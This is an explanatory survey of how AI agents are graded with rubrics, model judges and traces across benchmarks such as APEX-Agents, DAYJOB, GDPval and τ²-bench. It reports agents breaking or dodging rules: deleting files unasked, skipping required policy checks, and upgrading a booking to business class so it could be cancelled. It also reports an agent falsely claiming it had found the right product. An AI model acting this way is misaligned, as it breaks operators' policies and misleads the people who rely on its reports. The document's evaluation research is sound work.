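Vidgen and colleagues checked the judge against 747 expert verdicts. It wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that agents had met (1.9 per cent) and wrongly passed 7 of the 535 they hadn't (1.3 per cent). It also graded the experts' reference answers to all 480 tasks without a mistake. Those answers were graded on about 1,950 criteria, so a false-fail rate of 1.9 per cent would have produced about 37 errors. Reference answers are evidently easier to grade, perhaps because the same expert wrote both the answer and the rubric.

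The judge ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the top-scoring model. When grading that model's work, the judge wrongly passed one of the 84 labelled criteria, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight bias toward its own answers.

Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 per cent of the criteria on average, and met all of them in 24 per cent of attempts. Newer models score higher, and the WorkForge team measured a pass rate of 42.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

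A rubric can also miss damage that its author didn't anticipate. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 attempts, though no task called for it. The judge can see a deletion in its log of changes, but it lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

### DAYJOB: a brief request and a long rubric

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Surge AI, the company behind CoreCraft, in which the agent has to work out what the task is. One request is only for a short document about a case for "the upcoming M&M", a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting. The agent can't ask questions, so it has to find what it needs in the files, many of which are irrelevant or out of date.

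| | APEX-Agents | DAYJOB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 480 in banking, consulting and law | 50 in healthcare, 80 in finance |
| Experts' estimate of the time needed | 1.8 hours | 13.6 hours in healthcare, 16.6 in finance |
| Average number of criteria | 4 | 56 in healthcare, 66 in finance |
| Judge | Reads the output and a log of changes, one criterion at a time | Opens files, runs code and can read the trace, all criteria in one session |
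| Check of the judge against experts | 747 verdicts | None reported |
| Best pass rate at publication | 24.0% | 24.7% in healthcare, 23.9% in finance |

In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send them. One share price is quoted in South African cents, but somebody entered it as rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The rubric has 20 criteria. The agent has to find the error, put the overstatement at between $25.5 million and $25.9 million, and recommend holding the reports until the position is corrected.

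The rubric also contains prohibitions. For example, the agent must not call another share's price wrong, because that price is correct after a stock split. Without prohibitions, an agent could score well by reporting every price as suspicious. They make up 16 per cent of the healthcare criteria and 8 per cent of the public finance criteria.

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recommended holding the fund's reports, but only because of two smaller pricing problems totaling $132,000. It missed the $25.7 million error and wrote that there was no other reason for delay. Fixing only the problems in its memo would have left the client's reports badly wrong.

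The judge runs on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same container as the agent's work. Its instructions are to recompute values, look at the files as a reader would see them, and cite evidence for each verdict. If the agent's final message claims that a file contains something, the judge has to check. It can take up to 90 seconds per criterion, or 75 minutes for a rubric of 50. That is acceptable for a benchmark, but a training run with 16 attempts per task would need up to 20 hours of judging per task, although a lab could grade the attempts in parallel.

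Finley and colleagues don't report how often the judge is right. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, so a check for favouritism would also be useful. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI model to judge MKA because one of the models they tested was Google's own.

Across the 30 configurations that Finley and colleagues tested, the median pass rate was 0.6 per cent in healthcare and 2.5 per cent in finance. These rates are low largely because an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. Opus 5.5's pass rate in healthcare would rise from 24.7 to 37.8 per cent if an attempt could miss one criterion, and to 62.4 per cent if it had to meet only 90 per cent of them. But the criteria are unweighted, so with a lower threshold an attempt could pass despite a serious mistake. In the fund task, an agent could release the reports too early and still meet 95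 per cent of the criteria.

### The arithmetic of many criteria

When an attempt has to meet every criterion, small error rates add up, as they do with all-or-nothing programmatic checks. The table assumes that results on different criteria are independent.

| Criteria | Agent that meets each one 95% of the time meets all | Judge that is right 97% of the time passes flawless work |
| --- | --- | --- |
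| 4 | 81% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 54% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% |

With 20 criteria, this agent and this judge produce a pass rate of 20 per cent, although 36 per cent of the attempts are flawless. The judge fails nearly half of the flawless attempts. It passes an attempt that misses one criterion less than 2 per cent of the time, because it would have to make a mistake on that criterion and no other. About 97 per cent of the attempts that pass are therefore flawless.

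In practice, results on different criteria aren't independent. If Opus 5.5 met each of 50 criteria independently and met all of them 24.7 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of its attempts would meet at least 90 per cent of the criteria. The actual figure in healthcare is 62.4 per cent. When the agent fails, it often misses many criteria together, as it would if one wrong input spoiled every later conclusion. A judge probably makes mistakes in clusters too, for example when it overlooks a whole page. For a judge with the same average accuracy, clustering would let more flawless work pass than the table suggests.

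For MKA, Singh and colleagues report the share of rubric criteria that agents meet, weighted by importance. They don't report how often agents meet the whole rubric, because tasks average 71 criteria each and one mistake by the judge could fail an entire deliverable. The judge's false passes and false fails nearly cancel out in the weighted share, leaving it about one percentage point too high.

### Weights, requirements and penalties

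For a rubric with weights *w* and verdicts *c*, each 1 or 0, the weighted share is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the six criteria for the credit memo have weights of 1, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 5. An agent overlooks the insurance payout and recommends the loan, but otherwise writes a good memo. The memo fails criteria 2 and 4. It meets criterion 6 as first worded, because the recommendation follows from the risks it describes and its wrong ratio. The memo scores 12/20, or 0.60, even though the bank could lose its money by following the recommendation.

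The author can change this score in several ways. If every criterion is required, the score is 0. If criterion 6 counts only when the ratio is right, it is 0.35. A penalty of 4 for treating the payout as regular income makes it 0.40. In MKA, experts recorded such prerequisites for 29.5 per cent of criteria, but the published scores are calculated without them. *TRCA* (2026) describes a training method called GEAR that uses prerequisites to deny credit to conclusions when the steps they depend on are wrong.

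Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, combine requirements, weights and penalties in Baidu's benchmark of 100 office tasks:

$$\text{Score} = U \cdot \frac{\max\left(0, \sum_c w_c I_c\right)}{\sum_{c:\, w_c > 0} w_c}$$

*U* is 1 if the file passes every usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited, and 0 otherwise. *I* is 1 if a criterion applies. Criteria for damage to the file have negative weights. Experts revised the rubrics, and coding agents turned them into programs. The experts then compared the programs' scores with their own on each criterion.

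This rule is very strict. Screened office workers did each task at least twice, yet the better submissions averaged only 27.79 out of 100, and 29 per cent of them scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the tasks and the penalties. But if people who had qualified for the job score zero this often, a zero may not mean that an employer would reject the work.

WorkForge computes the share of programmatic checks passed and the average of the judge's marks out of 10, and stores the two separately. In an experiment on choosing traces for training, the developers averaged them:

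$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{prog}} + \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{sem}}$$

One task is to produce a briefing on investment returns, graded on 8 programmatic checks and 15 judged criteria. The programmatic checks make up half the total, so each one, such as whether the workbook opens, is worth 6.25 per cent. A judged criterion, such as comparing regions over the same years, is worth at most 3.3 per cent. These individual weights result from the number of criteria of each kind, not from anyone's decision about how much each should count.

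The developers trained a model on 1,000 traces that scored at least 0.7 on this average. The model scored 22.1 on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, compared with 15.6 when only the judge's score had to reach 0.7 and 14.9 when only the programmatic score did. The size of the gain is surprising, because a trace that passes every programmatic check needs only 0.4 from the judge to qualify. The developers say that experts have done only limited checks of the graders.

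### From a rubric score to a reward

The WorkForge model learned by imitation, but a rubric score can also be the reward in GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, tried this in 2025 on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The model being trained answered each question 16 times.

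The researchers compared two ways of computing the reward. In the first, a judge marked whether the answer met each criterion, and code calculated the weighted share of criteria met. In the second, which worked slightly better, the judge read the answer and the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows results for the second method and its alternatives on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

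| What the judge had during training | Score after training |
| --- | --- |
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', as long as the model had a reference answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning the judge's biases. But that can't easily explain why the trained models also improved on multiple-choice science questions.

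These tasks each required a single written answer. Agents can take tens of steps, and Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRACO* that one score is a poor signal for that many. Their method scores the rubric once at the end, then divides the credit for each criterion among the steps responsible for it. This raised the model's score by 5.3 points on τ-bench, which wasn't used in training.

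Other successors change the criteria or how they combine. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt meets, so some methods write new criteria as the model improves. *EvoRS* (2026) lists several of them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead starts with a few criteria from a fixed rubric and adds more every 100 training steps. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model searches for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turns them into criteria.

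With a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones, which is how the faulty credit memo got 0.60. To prevent this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. If the memo's ratio, explanation of the payout and recommendation were grouped, it would get no credit for any of them.

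Grouping doesn't help with the judge's random mistakes, and *Before the Rollout Ends* warns that GRPO can amplify them. Suppose eight credit memos are equally good and the judge marks each on 20 criteria with 97 per cent accuracy. It will get about five of the 160 verdicts wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is below 1 per cent, so the scores will almost always differ. GRPO then divides by the scores' small standard deviation, which magnifies the differences, and trains on them even though the memos are equally good.

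## Why do competent graders disagree about judgement-heavy work?

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's and counting every difference as the judge's mistake. This assumes that another expert would have given the same verdicts. Two experts will nearly always agree on the total on an expense report, but they often disagree about a memo or a slide deck, even if both know the work well and take their time.

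### What GDPval's experts did

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how often experts agree about such work. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. Experts then graded models' work on 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

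An expert from the same occupation reads the request and reference files, ranks two or more deliverables without knowing who or what produced them, and writes down the reasons. A model wins if the expert prefers its deliverable to the professional's. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes. One pass through CoreCraft's training set requires 16,000 grades, which would take experts 16,000 hours at an hour each.

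The experts could sometimes guess which deliverables came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

An expert who compares deliverables doesn't have to list in advance what makes a good one, or decide how many points to deduct for a weak introduction. But the result is only relative. A win rate counts all losses alike, whether the model chose a dull layout or gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. When other experts reviewed the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, about 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better.

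To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score *H* of 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if she preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so opposite verdicts count as 0, and a win against a tie counts as one half. By this measure, the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. An automated grader running on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7 per cent of the time, not counting 12 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably, such as those that require internet access.

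The five-point gap is larger than it looks because graders sometimes agree by luck. Two graders who chose winners by tossing a coin would agree 50 per cent of the time, and two who picked at random among win, tie and loss would score 56 per cent. The experts are therefore only 15 to 21 points above chance, and the automated grader's margin is between a quarter and a third smaller.

Chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78 per cent of the time.

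If every comparison has a right answer and experts make mistakes independently, the experts' 71 per cent agreement rate implies that each is wrong about 18 per cent of the time, rather than 29 per cent. Two experts who are each right about 82 per cent of the time are both right in 68 per cent of cases and both wrong in 3 per cent. But the same agreement rate could also arise if many comparisons have no right answer, for example because some accountants prefer a detailed report and others a short one.

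This limits what agreement with experts can prove about a grader. If each expert is right 82 per cent of the time, a perfect grader would agree with any one of them only 82 per cent of the time, and the other 18 per cent would look like the grader's mistakes. If the experts share a weakness, such as being too impressed by tidy formatting, a grader with the same weakness would agree with them more often than one that noticed the wrong figures. Agreement can show that a grader differs from experts about as much as they differ from each other, but other evidence, such as recomputing the figures, is needed to show that the grader is right where they disagree.

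### Correcting for chance

The usual correction for lucky agreement is *Cohen's kappa*. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two bank managers each mark the same two batches of 100 credit memos as pass or fail. Nearly all the memos in the first batch are good, and about half of those in the second are.

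| | Mostly good memos | Mixed memos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both managers pass the memo | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Both fail it | 2 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the mostly good batch, each manager passes 90 per cent of the memos, so by chance they would both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, agreeing on 82 per cent. Their actual agreement, 84 per cent, is hardly better. Of the 18 memos that at least one manager failed, both failed only two. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa because the basic formula ignores the order of scores, and theirs are ordered, with a tie halfway between a win and a loss.

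Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 language models used as judges, across about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that experts have compared, a judge with 85 per cent raw agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, since 85 per cent agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest is probably because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie.

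A comparison with JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, is more revealing.

| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench (correctness) | Kappa on MT-Bench (expert preference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Range of all 21 judges | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Kappas from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but their ranges differ greatly. Replacing GPT-4o with a model two years newer made a large difference on tasks with right or wrong answers, but almost none when the judge had to predict an expert's preference. If experts' preferences vary from person to person, even the best judge can't predict them much better than these models did.

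### A law exam and a checklist

Two recent checks of model judges seem to contradict each other. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) studied German law exams, in which the candidate gets a set of facts and writes a reasoned solution. Their rubric awards up to 100 points across ten dimensions, such as correctness of the result, depth of argument and language. For each of 15 cases, they chose three solutions: one by a person, one by a person working with AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each solution blind.

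The highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The pass mark is 50, so a middling solution could easily pass with one reviewer and fail with another. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The average gap between the highest and lowest grade was 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 18, compared with 5.2 in BenGER. This gap tends to widen with more graders, so BenGER's three reviewers probably disagreed more than Hufeld's 23 did.

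The model judge's marks for individual solutions differed from the reviewers' by 10.8 points on average. Its average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but a judge that gave every solution the average mark would match it just as closely. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones, although with only 15 model-written solutions the difference could be chance. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers on whether a solution should pass had a kappa of 0.60.

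*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. It tests whether agents follow a written procedure, for instance when correcting a bibliography. The judge and a human agreed on about 96 per cent of 941 yes-or-no decisions about one agent's work, with a kappa of about 0.90.

The difference lies in how much each rubric leaves to the grader, not in whether there is one, since BenGER's reviewers and judge all used the same rubric. BenGER's reviewers have to decide how many points an argument's depth deserves. For SkillForgeBench, experts split complicated rules into single requirements and gave each an explicit condition for passing, so most of the judgement took place before anyone graded an attempt.

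The 96 per cent figure therefore shows that a person and a model can apply fixed criteria in the same way, but it does not show whether work that meets those criteria is good. Li and colleagues asked two experts to rate the tasks and criteria from 1 to 5 on points such as relevance, and 95.9 per cent of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. But both experts' ratings averaged about 4.5, and when most ratings are 4s and 5s, nearly any two are within a point. Even if every criterion is relevant, the list can still leave out the most important one.

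Judges can disagree even when they apply the same criteria. SkillForgeBench used GPT-5.5 as its judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded 50 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, the share of deliverable criteria met fell only from 82 to 78 per cent, but the share of attempts that met all their deliverable criteria fell from 52 to 30 per cent. The two judges ranked the three agents they both graded in the same order.

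### Five things that make judgement hard to grade

*Several answers may be acceptable.* Grading can still be easy if a test can check them all. Programmers can fix a bug in many ways, and a good test accepts every fix that works by running the program. A legal argument has no equivalent test. BenGER's judge gets a reference solution for each case, and some of its disagreement with the reviewers was over solutions that used different reasoning from the reference to reach their result. A more detailed rubric could list every acceptable line of reasoning if its author could think of them all, but lawyers may still disagree about whether a particular one belongs on the list.

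*Experts use standards that they can't fully state.* A designer may see that a slide deck looks amateurish but struggle to say why. GDPval's graders explained their rankings in writing, but when OpenAI sorted the explanations by type, it had to leave some out because they gave no clear reason for the ranking.

Some of these standards can be written down, though. OpenAI gave GPT-5 detailed instructions on layout, such as making most charts at least half as wide as the page and looking at an image of every page before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had marred over half of its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent. The model's win rate rose by five points. More detailed rubrics can therefore capture part of what seems like taste.

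When a standard is hard to put into words, graders can compare pieces of work instead, because an expert can recognise the better slide deck without explaining her choice. But comparison doesn't ensure that two experts have the same standard. GDPval's experts graded this way and agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

*The author writes the criteria before seeing the solutions.* Claude Opus 4.5 failed the airline task after upgrading the customer because the task's author hadn't foreseen that route. SkillForgeBench reduces the risk of overlooking a solution by having an agent attempt each task twice, once with the written procedure and once without, and drafting the criteria from the differences. Experts then edit the criteria. The two attempts reveal only the solutions that one agent happens to find. That agent ran on GPT-5.5, and Li and colleagues left all GPT models out of their ranking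 because the tasks and criteria might favour them.

An author can also revise the rubric's criteria whenever an unexpected solution turns up. But she first has to decide whether the solution is good, which is the judgement the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Graders can weigh the same qualities differently.* In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two graders comparing a better-looking slide deck with a more accurate one could agree on every mark out of ten and still prefer different decks, if one gives accuracy 70 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40 per cent.

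| | Accuracy | Design | Score from the grader who stresses accuracy | Score from the grader who stresses design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, accurate deck | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Attractive, careless deck | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

Two graders can agree about everything they see in two slide decks and still choose different winners, because one cares more about accuracy and the other about design. More detailed criteria wouldn't help. Fixed weights would make the graders agree, but only because somebody else had decided how much each quality matters. Weights that suit a deck for an auditor may be wrong for one that has to win over a customer.

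Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice in *Agent-ValueBench*. Each of their 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict, and a judge scores how far the agent acted on each. The scores describe the agent's priorities without treating either value as the right one. This works for a study of how agents behave, but an employer who wants to train an agent has to decide which value should take priority.

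*Some consequences appear only later.* Suppose a customer who spends thousands a year at an online shop asks for a refund two days after the deadline, and the agent refuses. The policy supports the refusal, and the database is correct that evening. A month later, the customer has moved to a competitor. If the shop had made an exception, she might have stayed, or she might have told her friends that the deadline doesn't matter.

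Finer rubrics, comparison and extra graders all fail here because every grader sees the same database on the same evening, before the consequences of the work are known. A builder could run the simulation for another few months, but would have to write a rule for when customers leave, and the grade would then depend on that rule. Even real outcomes are only a rough guide to the quality of the work, since a bank may get its money back after a careless credit memo, or lose it after a careful one because the borrower's bakery burns down.

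### Would more graders settle it?

Adding graders helps when they disagree because of carelessness or bad luck. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert finds it 82 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent experts is right 91 per cent of the time. BenGER shows a similar benefit, as its reviewers differed widely on individual solutions but their average had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

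A panel doesn't help in the same way when experts want different things. If 60 per cent of designers prefer the attractive deck and 40 per cent the plain one, a larger panel will measure that split more precisely but won't show that the 40 per cent are wrong. A majority vote hides the split. Nagl and colleagues argue for treating a legal grade as a range of plausible expert opinions. A benchmark can report such a range, but a training procedure such as GRPO needs one number for each attempt.

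Another problem with panels of model judges is that the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If three judges always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one, and their unanimous verdict would look more trustworthy than it was.

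BenGER reports a similar result. Nagl and colleagues tested whether each of six model judges could replace a human reviewer. All six did worse on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, regardless of which company made the judge's model. This matters for training because every solution there is model-written.

### Biases of model judges

Model judges also have biases that have little to do with the quality of the work. The order of two answers can affect which one a judge prefers. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose one position about 69 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 58 per cent.

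Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal a judge's bias towards an answer's position, because a judge that always chose the answer on the left would give the same verdict each time. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both gave almost the same verdicts as before, although both were strongly biased. A simple remedy is to swap the answers and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, but this requires twice as many judgements.

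Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any of the 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges, recording which answer was longer, and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one, as they should. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that also look at images, a wordier version of the same answer swayed judges more than the order did.

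A low correlation between length and graders' preferences across pairs of ordinary answers doesn't prove that padding an answer wouldn't improve its grade, because those answers differ in many ways besides length. Comparing an answer with a padded copy isolates the effect of padding better, since little else changes. This matters for training because adding words is one of the easiest things for a model to learn.

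Many judges also favour their own output. *MM-JudgeBias* found that they tended to score it higher, while *Judging the Judges* found that the tendency varied between models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own text for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains.

GDPval's GPT-5 grader can be checked against human experts' verdicts. It agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, partly because that work is closer to the professionals' and the experts also agree less about it. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on work by other companies' models, which suggests that it is somewhat biased towards OpenAI's models.

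Partly met criteria are another source of bias. Suppose a criterion requires a credit memo to identify the insurance payout and explain why it isn't regular income, and the memo only identifies it. A judge that has to answer yes or no must give the memo either full credit for half the work or no credit at all.

Judges can also be too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study in which models marking essays penalised minor errors that people discounted. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on SkillForgeBench may partly reflect different rounding habits, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Splitting the criterion in two removes the problem in this case, but a criterion such as "explains the main risk clearly" is harder to split.

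### How small a check can be

Anyone who relies on a judge should ask how many human verdicts stand behind its accuracy figure.

| Benchmark | Work that people also graded | Agreement between judge and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkillForgeBench | 941 decisions on 50 tasks, all by one agent | 96%, kappa about 0.90 |
| BenGER | 45 solutions to 15 cases | Kappa 0.60 on pass or fail |
| CORPGEN | 11 attempts | About 90% or 40%, depending on the judge |

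The 941 decisions provide less information than 941 independent ones would, because one misunderstood file can affect every decision about a task. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks, and estimate the disagreement at roughly 2 to 5 per cent. They can't say whether it would be higher for an agent that behaves differently.

*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project that simulates office employees with many tasks at once, has the smallest sample. The researchers labelled 11 attempts and compared two judges with their labels. The judge that inspected the finished files agreed with the labels about 90 per cent of the time, while the judge given only the trace and screenshots agreed about 40 per cent.

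The advantage of opening the files is plausible, but the accuracy figure is very uncertain. If "about 90 per cent" means 10 of the 11 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 59 to almost 100 per cent. Estimating a 90 per cent agreement rate to within five points would have required about 140 attempts.

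## What does scoring the trace add to scoring the result?

Most of the graders described so far check the database, file or answer an agent leaves behind. The trace records the steps the agent took to produce it. Suppose the agent that refunded Mr Lind's lamp by mistake had noticed the error and reversed it before refunding Ms Okafor. The end state could then match the gold state, and only the trace would show that the shop had briefly given money to the wrong customer.

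### What an end state hides

Scoring only the end state misses skipped checks, as well as mistakes that the agent later undoes. An airline may require its agents to confirm that a customer hasn't flown any part of a trip before they cancel it. An agent that cancels without checking still reaches the right end state if the ticket is unused. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for such cases in τ²-bench's airline tasks. According to Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, they found that 8 to 17 per cent of state-changing calls violated policy even though the end state was correct.

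*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports higher rates for an agent without safeguards. In attempts that passed, the agent made 25.4 per cent of its changes in the airline tasks and 47.6 per cent in the shop tasks without first doing every required lookup. Code that translates the policy into rules determines which lookups are required, so the rates are too high if it requires a lookup that a careful employee could skip.

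Skipped checks hardly matter in a test of 50 tasks if the results are right, and they don't lower the pass rate. But an agent that skips them while cancelling thousands of bookings for an airline will sooner or later cancel one that the customer has partly used.

An agent can also reach an accepted end state by breaking a rule. In an airline attempt described in *Soteria* (2026), a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class so it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave the attempt full marks, but *Soteria* counts two violations.

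Lucky guesses are harder to spot when only the result is scored. An agent asked which one of five jobs failed can guess correctly a fifth of the time without opening a log. Ning and colleagues detected Kimi K3's apparent guesses about Jordan Avery's preferences only because they graded its questions as well as its bookings.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace contains the agent's messages and tool calls, and sometimes its written reasoning, but an agent can make a decision without writing down why. If it reads an order whose refund deadline has passed and refuses the refund without explaining why, the grader can't tell whether it noticed the deadline or refuses everyone. Testing the agent on a similar order within the deadline would show this better than reading the trace more closely.

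An agent's written reasons can also be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 traces of agents using websites. In one, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the model judge accepted this claim.

Agents don't always have the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending documents, where the policy depends on who the recipient is and what the documents are for. If the agent doesn't have this information, the trace won't contain it either, so a serious leak will look the same in the trace as an ordinary favour.

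### Four graders on the same attempts

Im had four graders score the same 2,160 attempts at 90 τ²-bench tasks, 50 from the airline and 40 from the shop. Two agents, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on GPT-4.1 mini (both from 2025), attempted every task three times under each of four conditions. The conditions differed in the safeguards between the agent and the database.

| Grader | What it uses |
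| --- | --- |
| Gold-state scoring | The final database and the author's list of required actions |
| Model judge | The customer's script, the conversation and the tool calls |
| Model judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy |
| Boundary evaluator | Whether the task expects a change, and whether the trace shows one |

The boundary evaluator is a rule that needs no model. It fails an attempt if the agent makes a change when the task expects none, or makes no change when the task expects one, and it passes all other attempts.

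The model judge, running on GPT-4.1 mini, graded each attempt twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2 per cent of cases. It agreed with gold-state scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that gold-state scoring failed, and failed just 17 of those that gold-state scoring passed. Passing every attempt unread would have produced 53.4 per cent agreement, so reading the conversations raised agreement by less than three points. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with gold-state scoring (kappa) was about 0.07.

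This doesn't yet prove the judge wrong, because gold states contain errors too. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 of the attempts without seeing any grader's verdict. For each attempt, they answered three questions:

- Did the agent handle the request correctly?
- Did it comply with the policy?
- Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone?

The annotators' independent answers matched for 84 per cent of attempts on the question about handling the request, 75 per cent on the one about changing the database and 65 per cent on the one about the policy. After meeting to clarify the policy criterion, they answered that question again and agreed 74 per cent of the time, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. They then discussed and settled the remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 attempts.

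In 11 of the labelled attempts, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Because long transcripts had been shortened for the judge, Im repeated the test with complete ones and also tried stronger models.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Correct attempts failed (of 55) |
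| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Gold-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the 11 forbidden changes, along with changes the agent failed to make or got wrong. The 55 correct attempts are those for which the annotators answered yes to all three questions.

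GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when the policy was in its prompt, but it also rejected 73 per cent of the correct attempts. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because the annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state. An agent could therefore break a rule, correct the mistake and still count as compliant. A judge that applied the policy to every step might reject the same attempt, and the research on skipped checks suggests that such attempts are common. Im has published the traces, so another researcher could sort the 40 rejections by reason.

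The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. An attempt counted as one if the annotators called the decision wrong and the agent had made a change when none was expected. The evaluator fails every attempt with an unexpected change, so it couldn't have missed any of the 11. Its detection of 24 of the 53 wrong decisions is a fairer measure. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

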